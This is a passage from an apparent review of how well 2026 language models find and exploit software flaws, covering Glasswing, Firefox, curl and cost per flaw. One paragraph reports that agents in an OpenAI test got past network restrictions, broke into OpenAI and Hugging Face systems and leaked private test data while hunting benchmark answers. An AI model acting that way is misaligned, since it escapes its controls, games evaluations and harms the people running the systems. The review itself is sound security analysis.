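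A better method is to use flaws that have never been public. This is the main advantage of the nonpublic environments that Heldt and colleagues built, although they caution that a flaw without a published solution could still have reached the training data in another form. Scores there were mostly much lower than on the 209 public flaws. That doesn't prove leakage raised the public scores, because the two sets also differed in difficulty, models and grading. Cheng and colleagues instead used smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They tested the models on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after every model's training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation, so recall can't explain that result.

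Knowledge of a flaw recalled from training data still helps a real attacker whose target hasn't installed an old patch, so leakage matters more for claims about zero-days than for claims about N-days.

Agents can also look for the answers during a test. To prevent this, Ding and Wu disabled web search, and Sheng and colleagues cut off network access. Heldt and colleagues report that in a July 2026 test at OpenAI, agents running with reduced safeguards exploited unknown flaws to get past network restrictions while searching for a benchmark's solutions. The agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and copied private test data into a public dataset. The incident shows real offensive ability that a benchmark score would not record, and how secret test answers can become public.

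### Tests without the usual safeguards

Laboratory tests often leave out safeguards that protect the target. Anthropic's exploit test ran without Firefox's sandbox, and ExploitGym's main results come from runs with several defenses switched off. Such tests show whether a model can do one part of an attack, but they overstate how often it would succeed against a fully protected system.

The second kind restricts the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to block them, but may relax these limits for testers. Heldt and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol through an OpenAI program that gives approved users access for security work. An ordinary customer who asked for the same exploit might be refused. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped to ask for confirmation instead of acting, and suggested this was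 probably due to its safety training.

Tests of models without safeguards help estimate what an attacker could do with an open-weight or stolen model. For a model that people can use only through its developer's service, the strength of the safeguards matters as much as the test score, and most of these tests don't measure it.

### The missing test of help to people

Almost all of these tests measure what a model does on its own. Heldt and colleagues say that "help" in their title means the agent's performance, not an improvement in what people can do. But attackers and defenders are mostly people who use models as tools, and the gain defined in the first section is the difference a model makes to what they can achieve.

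A model with a low test score could still help an expert a great deal. If it suggests ten places to look and one is right, an automatic test may count nine failures, while an experienced researcher may save a week. A high-scoring model could add little if the expert would have found the same flaws anyway. Beginners may gain more than experts, which would matter most if it let many more people carry out attacks. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. They don't report how many attempts failed or compare the engineers with similar people who worked without the model.

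A proper test would randomly assign security workers to work with or without a model, give both groups the same flaws to find, exploit or repair, and compare their results and the hours they spent. It would need separate groups of beginners and experts. The result is hard to guess. In a code-writing experiment that Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

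## What defenders found when they ran the models on real software

Laboratory tests mostly use known flaws. When defenders run the same models on software in daily use, they learn whether the models find flaws that people and fuzzers missed, and how much work the reports create for the people who receive them.

### From noise to real bugs

For much of 2025, open-source maintainers complained of "slop", confident reports written by language models about flaws that did not exist. Josh Aas (2026), who runs the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, wrote in July 2026 that most model-written reports in 2025 were slop, but that one received in 2026 was probably about a real bug. He added that the reports were often wrong about a bug's severity or exploitability.

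That is one person's impression, but figures from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, support it. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that he was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that their quality was higher than ever (quoted in Willison, 2026, *26th May 2026*). According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, curl was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities. Stenberg later said about 43% described ordinary bugs, so nearly 60% of reports pointed to something real. The confirmed share had only returned to its level before the slop, so the larger change was in the number of good reports.

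Other projects saw similar growth. GitHub issues CVEs for many open-source projects, and it issued nearly six times as many in the first months of 2026 as a year earlier, according to *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck. No reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the reports and no project for more than about 7%, so one company's campaign can't explain the increase.

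Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, initially asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and flag flaws, but they raised too many false alarms for the method to be used widely. Its newer system makes the model write and run a test case and discards suspicions it can't reproduce, so maintainers receive the same kind of evidence that a fuzzer provides. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement to better models and better software around them. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security (*What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*) that the team had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total.

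In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an early bug-finding agent, had found a memory flaw in SQLite, the database engine built into most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google then failed to find the same flaw in 150 processor-hours of fuzzing. Big Sleep had started from recent changes to the code, an approach that also helped models in the AI Cyber Challenge.

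In July 2025 Google announced a second SQLite flaw, which it said only attackers had known about. Google's threat analysts had picked up signs of it, and Big Sleep located it before the attackers could use it widely. Finding this flaw mattered far more than finding an ordinary one because attackers already had it. But the analysts' tip guided Big Sleep's search, and most searches start without one.

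### Project Glasswing, stage by stage

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Under the project, about 50 partner organizations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, while Anthropic searches open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's figures are second-hand. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that outsiders can't measure what partners find and quietly fix in their own products.

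The open-source part is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its progress. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produces. One of six outside security firms then reproduces it, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them. The table compares the latest dashboard with the version Anthropic (2026) posted in May.

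| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after a check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without a check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

In early September, the dashboard showed 26,153 candidate vulnerabilities and 421 patched flaws. By 8 October there were over 29,000 candidates, and people had checked about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

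People are the bottleneck at every stage after the first. In November, 83% of the candidates had not been checked by anyone outside Anthropic. The firms had judged 6,009 findings real, but fewer than a third of those had gone to a maintainer by that route. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, so the 94.2% doesn't apply to the unchecked candidates.

A separate count from May covers only the 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. If the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would deserve the rating.

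In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched so few flaws. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many had too much work already. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By the end of August, all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May had passed 90 days, so the first reason no longer applies to them. Even if all 421 patches counted in early September were for these flaws, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of them. Unannounced fixes and duplicate reports could raise that share, but it is probably low mainly because maintainers have too much work.

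### The dispute over the figures

VulnCheck has been the campaign's most persistent critic. Much of the dispute concerns Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings the company has reported or plans to report. At first, each entry shows little more than a cryptographic fingerprint of the details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it posted the fingerprint and has not changed it since, but not that the finding is real.

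In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger, fewer than half of the 421 patched flaws on the dashboard. Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic normally withholds details until about 45 days after a patch. By November that period had ended for flaws patched before September, yet the ledger still showed only 217 fixes, while the dashboard showed 629. So the ledger seems incomplete for other reasons too.

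The dashboard's higher figure is still more believable. The best evidence for it is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which Garrity used public records to trace 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Not every CVE has a patch, and some of these may come from Anthropic's other work, but the ledger clearly leaves out many fixes.

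VulnCheck also reported that the ledger's duplicates had risen from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, and saw this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the rise doesn't measure rediscovery by others. More than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates, which means the campaign often counted one flaw more than once. Anthropic has removed them from its totals of reported flaws, which is why those totals fell between October and November.

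VulnCheck's September count gives better evidence of rediscovery. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them, about one for every eleven fixed findings in the ledger. That is close to the 7.7% rediscovery rate that Ozment found for Microsoft products two decades earlier. The figure is rough because maintainers can remove a flaw by accident while rewriting code, and attackers who find the same flaw don't report it.

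The share of findings judged real includes flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. This definition explains how the share could rise while duplicates and withdrawals grew, which VulnCheck thought odd. Although 94.2% of checked findings were real, a smaller share may have been new or worth a maintainer's time.

Anthropic's explanation is weaker on severity. Among findings that both the model and the maintainer had rated, the model called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic says the model rates findings without knowing each project's severity rules, and that the outside firms take this context into account. But across the 1,868 findings in the November comparison, the firms rated 76% high or critical, close to the model's 77%, although they moved many from critical to high. Either the firms also miss much of the context,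 or the findings that maintainers have rated differ from the rest. In both cases, the model's rating is a poor guide for a maintainer deciding what to fix first.

The security writer Bruce Schneier praised the Firefox results in April, but in June he criticized the wider campaign in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He objected that Anthropic asked readers to trust figures while withholding the details, that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

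The later data partly resolve this. The number of patched flaws rose from 97 to 629, or from 6% to 12% of those reported, so "almost none" is no longer accurate, although about 88% remain open or have no known patch. Anthropic has published details for many of the fixed flaws, but outsiders still can't examine the roughly 30,000 candidates that are not in the ledger, or most of what the partners found. Anthropic can't prove that Mythos is better without the missing data, and Schneier can't disprove that claim.

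### Firefox

Mozilla has published the most detailed account by a software maker. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025. In early 2026 Anthropic searched the browser with Claude Opus 4.6 and reported more than 100 bugs, 22 of them security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla fixed them and then built its own system on its fuzzing infrastructure, with many copies of a model each searching one file. It also automated later steps, such as removing duplicates and tracking fixes. When Mozilla gained access to Mythos Preview, it could switch models within the same system.

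In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs:

| How the bug was found | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Models in Mozilla's system found about four fifths of the month's bugs. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, and years of heavy fuzzing by Mozilla and outside researchers had not found them, so the models reached code paths that fuzzing had missed. Mozilla says this is especially true of flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, which fuzzers rarely find.

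Of the 271 flaws in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and doesn't try to write an exploit. An attacker usually needs several flaws to get through all of Firefox's defenses, so one high-rated flaw is usually not enough to take over a computer.

The logs also showed that the models tried and failed many times to escape the sandbox with a technique that outside researchers had used successfully several times. Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block the technique altogether. Unlike fixing flaws one at a time, a change like this also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

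Firefox also shows why CVE counts can mislead. Mozilla groups bugs it finds internally, and it assigned just three CVEs to 316 bugs in Firefox 150. A study that counts CVEs, such as Mosk's, would count those 316 bugs as three.

Davi Ottenheimer, who runs a security consultancy, complained that Mozilla had not properly compared Mythos with other models, and ran two cheaper Claude models as a test. They found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes, two of which Mythos had also found, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). This shows that cheaper models can find some of the same flaws, but not how many they would miss. By Mozilla's count, Mythos found about eight times as many flaws that month as the other models in the same system. But Mozilla doesn't report how long each model ran, and it presumably relied on its newest one, so the ratio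 is weak evidence of how much better Mythos is.

### curl

The curl project has used more of these tools than most projects, and its maintainers publish their verdicts. The table lists three searches with a known number of reported flaws.

| Search | Flaws or issues reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| A week's audit by Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 | 1 by 12 June |
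| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 |

Anthropic had described all five of the Mythos findings as confirmed, but three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug, according to Garrity. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote that Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, was cooperating with OpenAI and presumably used its models. The problems on the firm's list varied in severity, and the curl project had not finished assessing them at the time.

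The November search is the most informative, because curl's maintainers judged every finding. It used OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October, which sends a model's findings to projects that sign up. No human reviews the reports before they are sent (Anthropic, *OSS Scanner*, 2026). Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described.

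Most of the gap between the 11% confirmation rate and the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard comes from different definitions. Forty-one of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem in the code. The model was good at finding mistakes but much worse at judging whether a mistake lets anyone break the program's security. The maintainers had also recently tightened their definition of a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the confirmation rate. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities, and he was considering leaving the program if the findings stayed this trivial.

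The scanner rated 44 of the 45 findings low severity and one medium, so it did not exaggerate how serious they were. The Glasswing figures suggest that models often overstate severity.

Engineers at the security firm AISLE ran their own AI tool on curl for about a year, and their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026). AISLE, which sells the tool, points out that it found six flaws in curl in the weeks after Mythos had found one (AISLE, 2026). These later findings show that a program can still have many flaws after a leading model has searched it. They don't prove that AISLE's tool is better, since AISLE spent far more time on curl.

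By 18 November 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, about a third of all those the project has fixed in its nearly 30-year history. The work wore them out, and they refused to accept vulnerability reports throughout July. From late October they also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more volunteers could help assess them. This speeds up defenders' work but also shows attackers those flaws before there is a fix.

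### How many flaws remain

None of these campaigns shows how many flaws are left, but two separate searches of the same code would allow an estimate. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking how many of a second catch have marks. In the same way, if one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws appear in both, the total number is roughly

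n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two audits find 40 and 30 flaws with 10 in common, the estimated total is 120, of which 60 are still unknown. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find, and neither is true for language models. Similar models find similar flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also can't count flaws that neither search could have found.

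In Wang and colleagues' searches, GPT-4.1 found 7 flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. That overlap gives an estimate of about 39 flaws that models of this kind could find. The two models together found 25, which leaves at least 14 still to find. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on only four matches. Mozilla used several models and fuzzers on one browser and could make a better estimate if it recorded every method that found each bug, but its published figures assign each bug to a single source.

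### The same effort with other tools

The campaigns also don't show what fuzzers or skilled people would have found with the same money and time. Mozilla attributes about 37 of April's bugs to fuzzing and other methods, but it doesn't give the computing time or staff hours for any method. Over 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort, and that many people working on security would probably have produced some of the increase without the models.

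The best evidence that models added something is that they found old flaws in heavily fuzzed code. If a flaw has survived years of fuzzing, running the same fuzzers for another month would be unlikely to find it. Google's failure to find the first SQLite flaw by fuzzing is further evidence, although 150 processor-hours is little by the standards of OSS-Fuzz, and a new fuzz target aimed at the right code might have done better.

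Comparing the models with people is harder, because nobody has paid a team of experts to search Firefox or curl for as long as the models did. Aas doubts that human researchers would be more effective at reducing the number of flaws in a program, but that has not been measured.

### Whether the finds run out

If models are using up the flaws they can find, each new audit of a program should find fewer. Aas guessed in July that projects with enough money and motivation might remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. Mozilla wrote in May that it still had more flaws to find, and evidence from later in the year shows no general decline in the number found.

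Curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release in June, a record at the time. It fixed nine in a later release, after the month without reports, and 22 in October (Stenberg, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026). One of the October flaws was only the third that the project had rated high since 2021. AISLE says that a single audit produced 24 CVEs, 18 of which curl fixed in the October release, five months after Mythos had found just one. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reported on 20 October that the project's maintainers saw no end to the reports and expected no decrease for several months.

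The OpenJS Foundation, which coordinates many JavaScript projects, had a similar experience. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the foundation published 34 CVEs in September, its highest monthly total, even though it stopped all security work on the 17th. The number of Anthropic's candidates also grew faster over time, by about 3,000 between May and early September and by nearly 12,000 in the next two months.

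These totals depend on both how many flaws were left and how much searching was done. By the autumn, more people had access to capable models, the models had improved, and Anthropic had extended its search to more projects. The only hint that curl had fewer flaws left comes from OSS Scanner's reports in November, just weeks after the October fixes, in which all five confirmed flaws were of low severity. But the maintainers' stricter definition and the use of a different tool could also explain this. New code also adds flaws, and curl accepts about ten changes a day.

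A clear answer would need the same model to search the same version of a program several times on a fixed budget, counting only new finds each time. Later searches of newer versions would show how quickly new code adds flaws. Anthropic plans to rescan the projects in OSS Scanner periodically, and those scans could provide both measurements if it published the results of each one, along with the model and computing time used.

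## Kinds of flaw and cost per flaw, method by method

A language model changes the balance between attackers and defenders if it finds flaws that older tools would have missed, or finds the same flaws at lower cost. Which flaws a method can find depends on how it recognizes a mistake, and the cost per flaw determines who can afford to search for them.

The table compares six methods, with "unmeasured" marking any cell that has no published figure. The figures for static analysis, which searches source code for known patterns of mistakes without running it, come from *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They ran four conventional tools, one of which uses symbolic execution, and two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 265 known flaws and 24 current open-source projects.

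| Method | What it needs | Flaws it finds | Blind spots | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | A running program, a fuzz target, much computing | Memory errors and other crashes | Code no target reaches, rare trigger values, most logic flaws | Almost none, but most crashes don't affect security | Three to four machine-years per bug in Google's projects |
| Symbolic execution | Code and a definition of an error | Memory errors behind exact checks | Large programs, most logic flaws | None if the input reproduces the error; 86% for a tool that doesn't run the program | Unmeasured per flaw |
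| Static analysis | Source code and a rule for each mistake | Mistakes that match a rule | Functions peculiar to one project, mistakes without a rule | 77% to 100% of warnings | Minutes to hours of computing per project |
| 2016 contest systems | Small compiled programs on a simplified operating system | Memory errors that a crash can prove | Ordinary software, logic flaws | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
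| AI Cyber Challenge systems | Source code, fuzz targets, language models | Memory errors, and Java flaws that set off an automatic check | Code outside the fuzz targets, most logic flaws | None for proofs, which had to reproduce; many wrong patches | About $6,650 per planted flaw |
| Audits by current models | Source code, and tools to run it | Memory errors, injection flaws, logic flaws | Very large files, complex permission rules | 9% to 82% from reading code; about 6% of Anthropic's checked findings | About $50 per planted flaw, hundreds of dollars or more per new bug |

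### How each method recognizes a mistake

A fuzzer needs a visible failure, a static analysis tool needs a rule, and symbolic execution needs an error condition to solve for, so somebody has to define the mistake in advance. A language model can infer what code is for from its names, comments and surroundings, then look for ways it fails to do that. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found several complete login bypasses, as well as weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries. Most of these had no patch at the time, so outsiders could not check them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also reports that models can read the developer's intent, but that they struggle with the complex authorization rules of large companies.

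Li and colleagues' results show how much the kind of flaw matters. The table compares the two agents with CodeQL, a conventional tool.

| Kind of flaw | Flaws tested | Claude Code | Codex | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++: memory never released | 50 | 40 | 34 | 3 |
| C/C++: memory used after release | 25 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| C/C++: use of an empty pointer | 35 | 16 | 22 | 12 |
| Java: access to files outside the permitted folder | 49 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
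| Java: injected system commands | 11 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Java: injected web-page scripts | 28 | 18 | 14 | 1 |
| Java: injected program code | 17 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Java: files or connections never closed | 50 | 45 | 39 | 5 |

CodeQL came closest to the agents on null-pointer flaws, where a general rule works, but it issued 1,110 warnings to find 12 flaws. The gap was much wider for memory leaks, because large projects write their own functions to reserve and release memory, and CodeQL's rules don't cover them. When the researchers supplied a list of those functions, CodeQL found 28 of the 50 leaks instead of 3, Codex found 45 and Claude Code 48. Much of the models' advantage on leaks therefore comes from working out what a project's own functions do, which a person could write down for CodeQL.

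Among the C/C++ flaws, the agents did worst on use-after-free flaws, where a reader has to follow the order of events across a program. They also missed more flaws in large files. The flaws were public and some may have been in the models' training data, so the agents' totals probably overstate their ability somewhat.

These categories mostly have standard rules, so we can learn little from them about true logic flaws. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) tested models on Chrome's V8 engine, whose developers say that its vulnerabilities are mostly logic flaws that corrupt memory only when somebody exploits them. The paper's system, AFuzz, starts from a bug that the developers have already fixed. A model works out the cause, looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the engine, and writes a test to confirm it. In about a month, AFuzz found 37 new bugs, and the developers had fixed 28 of them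 by the time of writing. One of the new bugs resembled one that Google's Big Sleep had found in another part of the engine. The two pieces of code looked different and needed different kinds of input, so neither fuzzing from the old test nor searching for the old code's pattern would have found the new bug.

Even among flaws that crash a program, fuzzers and models are good at different things. Sheng and colleagues recorded which part of FuzzingBrain V2 triggered each of the 36 planted flaws it found. The background fuzzer triggered 21, including six of the seven overflows of the stack, a program's short-term memory. The fuzzer aimed at code a model had marked as suspicious triggered the other 15, including five of the six null-pointer flaws. The counts are small, and models also supplied some of the background fuzzer's starting inputs.

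### Two old flaws

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It is a memory error that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network, in an operating system known mainly for its security. They also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that processes video for nearly every major online service. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when the code was rewritten in 2010. FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, yet no fuzzer or code reviewer had found the flaw.

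Both are memory errors, the kind of flaw that fuzzers recognize best. The FFmpeg fuzzers presumably never produced an input that triggered the FFmpeg flaw. A fuzzer reaches a rare input only by chance, while a model can sometimes work out such an input from the code. Models can therefore add to fuzzing even for memory errors.

The age of a flaw is a poor guide to its danger. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker stop a machine but not take control of it, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. There is also no public sign that attackers found either one in all that time, so the chance that they would have used it was probably low, at least before they had similar models.

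### What it costs to find a flaw

The table lists published spending on searches by language models. The AI Cyber Challenge total comes from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and includes computing as well as model fees.

| Search | Spent | Found | Average per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 on planted flaws | $1,785.60 | 36 flaws | $49.60 |
| FuzzingBrain V2 on 19 real projects | About $3,800 | 41 flaws | About $93 |
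| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | Roughly $500 |
| AFuzz on V8, starting from old bugs | $2,978 | 9 bugs | $331 |
| AFuzz on V8, without old bugs | $3,102 | 2 bugs | $1,551 |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, seven systems | $359,000 | 54 planted flaws | $6,650 |

The $49.60 was measured under ideal conditions, since every program contained a flaw and the system started with the right fuzz target. Even so, about $945 of the $1,785.60 total went to searching for the four flaws that the system never found. The 36 successful searches cost about $23 each, so counting only those would have halved the cost per flaw. The $93 for real projects assumes that Sheng and colleagues spent their planned $200 on each project. It is probably too low, because they list only projects in which the system found something.

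A plain fuzzer was cheaper on the same planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran one for up to 96 core-hours per flaw in each of three runs. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, that comes to at most $576 for the 40 C flaws, or $19 for each of the 30 it found. FuzzingBrain V2 found six more flaws but cost about $1,200 more, or $200 per additional flaw. It would make sense for a defender to run the fuzzer first, then pay for the model to look for the remaining flaws.

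In heavily fuzzed code, most of the bugs that were cheap to find are gone. Google's three to four machine-years per bug would cost $1,300 to $1,750 at five cents per machine-hour, and only about a quarter of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds are vulnerabilities. The cost estimate depends on the assumed rental price, but these figures suggest that models can compete with fuzzing on cost in well-tested software.

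Carlini and colleagues ran the model on the OpenBSD code about 1,000 times, at an average of up to $20 a run, and the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. They warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Anyone looking for that flaw would have had to pay for the failed runs too. With one success in 1,000 runs, the true chance per run could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000, so finding the flaw again could cost anywhere from about $3,600 to $800,000 on average. But assigning the full cost of up to $20,000 to this one flaw would overstate its cost, since the same runs produced several dozen other findings.

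Park and Yun's reruns show how much hindsight lowers the cost per bug. They ran AFuzz five more times on each of the old bugs that had led to 21 discoveries. Its most thorough version found the same new bug again in 32 of 105 attempts. At $28.50 a run, that is about $93 per bug for someone who already knows where to start. The same version cost $316 per bug when it worked through 100 old bugs without that knowledge.

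Most of the V8 bugs were not serious vulnerabilities either. Google paid a total of $35,000 in rewards for four of them. Park and Yun don't say what the whole campaign cost, but at $19 to $28.50 for each of about 750 old bugs, the total would have been $14,000 to $21,000, or $3,600 to $5,300 per rewarded flaw.

DARPA put the AI Cyber Challenge's cost at about $152 per task and contrasted it with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A task means one successful proof, patch, verdict on a warning, or set of linked submissions. The $152 probably covers model fees alone, since the $82,000 spent on those would imply a plausible 540 successes. The full $359,000 would imply about 2,360, which is too many because the seven teams together found planted flaws 203 times and each find could lead to only a few successes. With computing included, each success cost about $665 and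 each team's find of a flaw about $1,770. Trail of Bits (2025) reported spending $181 per point, or about $1,400 for each of its 28 flaws, patches included. The contest's cost per task is not directly comparable to a bounty, which pays for a new flaw in software that people use.

Human audits are harder to price, because neither Anthropic nor Sheng and colleagues paid people to search the same code. At an assumed $100 an hour, the OpenBSD budget would pay for five weeks of one expert's work, but it is unknown whether that expert would have found as much.

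### The cost of checking

None of the model fees include the cost of having people check the results. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings and working out why the false ones were wrong, or about 25 minutes per warning. At $100 an hour, that is about $42 each.

On the 24 current projects, Codex issued 44 warnings, 35 of them real, for $129 in fees. Claude Code issued 131, 28 of them real, for $232. Claude Code was cheaper per warning, at $1.77 against $2.93, but its many false alarms made it more expensive per real flaw. With checking included, a real flaw cost about $57 with Codex and $206 with Claude Code, and fees made up only 4% to 6% of the total. Codex judged which of both tools' warnings were real. People who rechecked a sample agreed with 94% of its verdicts, but any bias toward its own warnings would make Codex look cheaper than it is.

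Conventional tools can cost more to use than models because people must review their warnings. CodeQL has no model fees, but it produced 6,345 warnings on one video project, which would take one person more than a year to review at 25 minutes each. About three quarters of the warnings in a sample were false.

Running the program removes most of the work of verifying flaws that cause a crash. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 Firefox bugs they had submitted from an earlier model proved real, because a sanitizer had confirmed each one. They don't have that check for logic flaws, so the flaws that only models can find also take the most work to verify. A person still has to judge the severity of both kinds. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed, but software maintainers later rated far fewer findings as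 serious.

### How prices moved in 2026

When Li and colleagues ran five specialized tools with their original models and again with the newer GPT-5.4, the average cost per project fell for three tools and rose for two. The cost of RepoAudit, an agent that traces data through a program, fell from $172.77 to $85.15. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites a figure of $2.54 per project from RepoAudit's developers, so costs on a developer's chosen projects may not carry over to larger ones.

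The clearest sign of falling prices comes from open-weight models. In the spring, Park and Yun tried two of them in AFuzz. Gemma 4 found nothing from 100 old bugs, and GLM-5.1 found one bug from 27. By October, *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had crashed the target program in all ten of its CyberGym tasks for $8.58 in total. GPT-5.5, in different agent software, succeeded in eight for $21.43. The tasks named the fuzz target and were probably easier than finding new bugs in V8, and Lu and Chen ran each only once. Still, at 86 cents a success, almost anyone could afford a capable search for this kind of flaw.

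The software around the model affected the cost even more than the choice of model. The same DeepSeek model in two other agents solved only five of the ten tasks, for $21.06 and $49.34. Lu and Chen suggest that these agents discarded earlier work and had to repeat it. Across 200 runs, agents spent 60% of their tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, on reading code and reasoning about how to trigger a flaw. A tool that saved notes from this work cut costs by 18% to 24% without lowering the success rate.

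Combining models with older methods saves more money. *OpenAnt* (2026) reports cutting the cost of analysis by more than 96% by using static analysis to discard irrelevant code before the model reads it. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a fuzzer for PDF readers that uses a model to prepare its tests. A full run cost $61 to $92 in fees, compared with $76 to $175 when a model wrote every test itself.

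### Who gains from cheaper searches

Suppose searching each of 1,000 programs costs $20,000, as it did for OpenBSD. Defending all of them takes $20 million, while an attacker who will settle for a flaw in any one can start with $20,000. If the price falls by 90%, the defenders need $2 million and the attacker can start with $2,000. The ratio is still 1,000 to 1, but many more attackers can afford a search. Large software makers could already afford one, so the lower price matters most for programs whose maintainers can't afford a search at either price.

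Finding a flaw is only part of an attacker's costs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that fuzzing and static analysis made some flaws cheap to find, but high-end attack research stayed expensive because a flaw's value depended on whether someone could exploit it reliably and combine it with others. Models are now reducing the cost of that work too. Defenders still have to pay for checking and repair, and cheaper models reduce those costs less.

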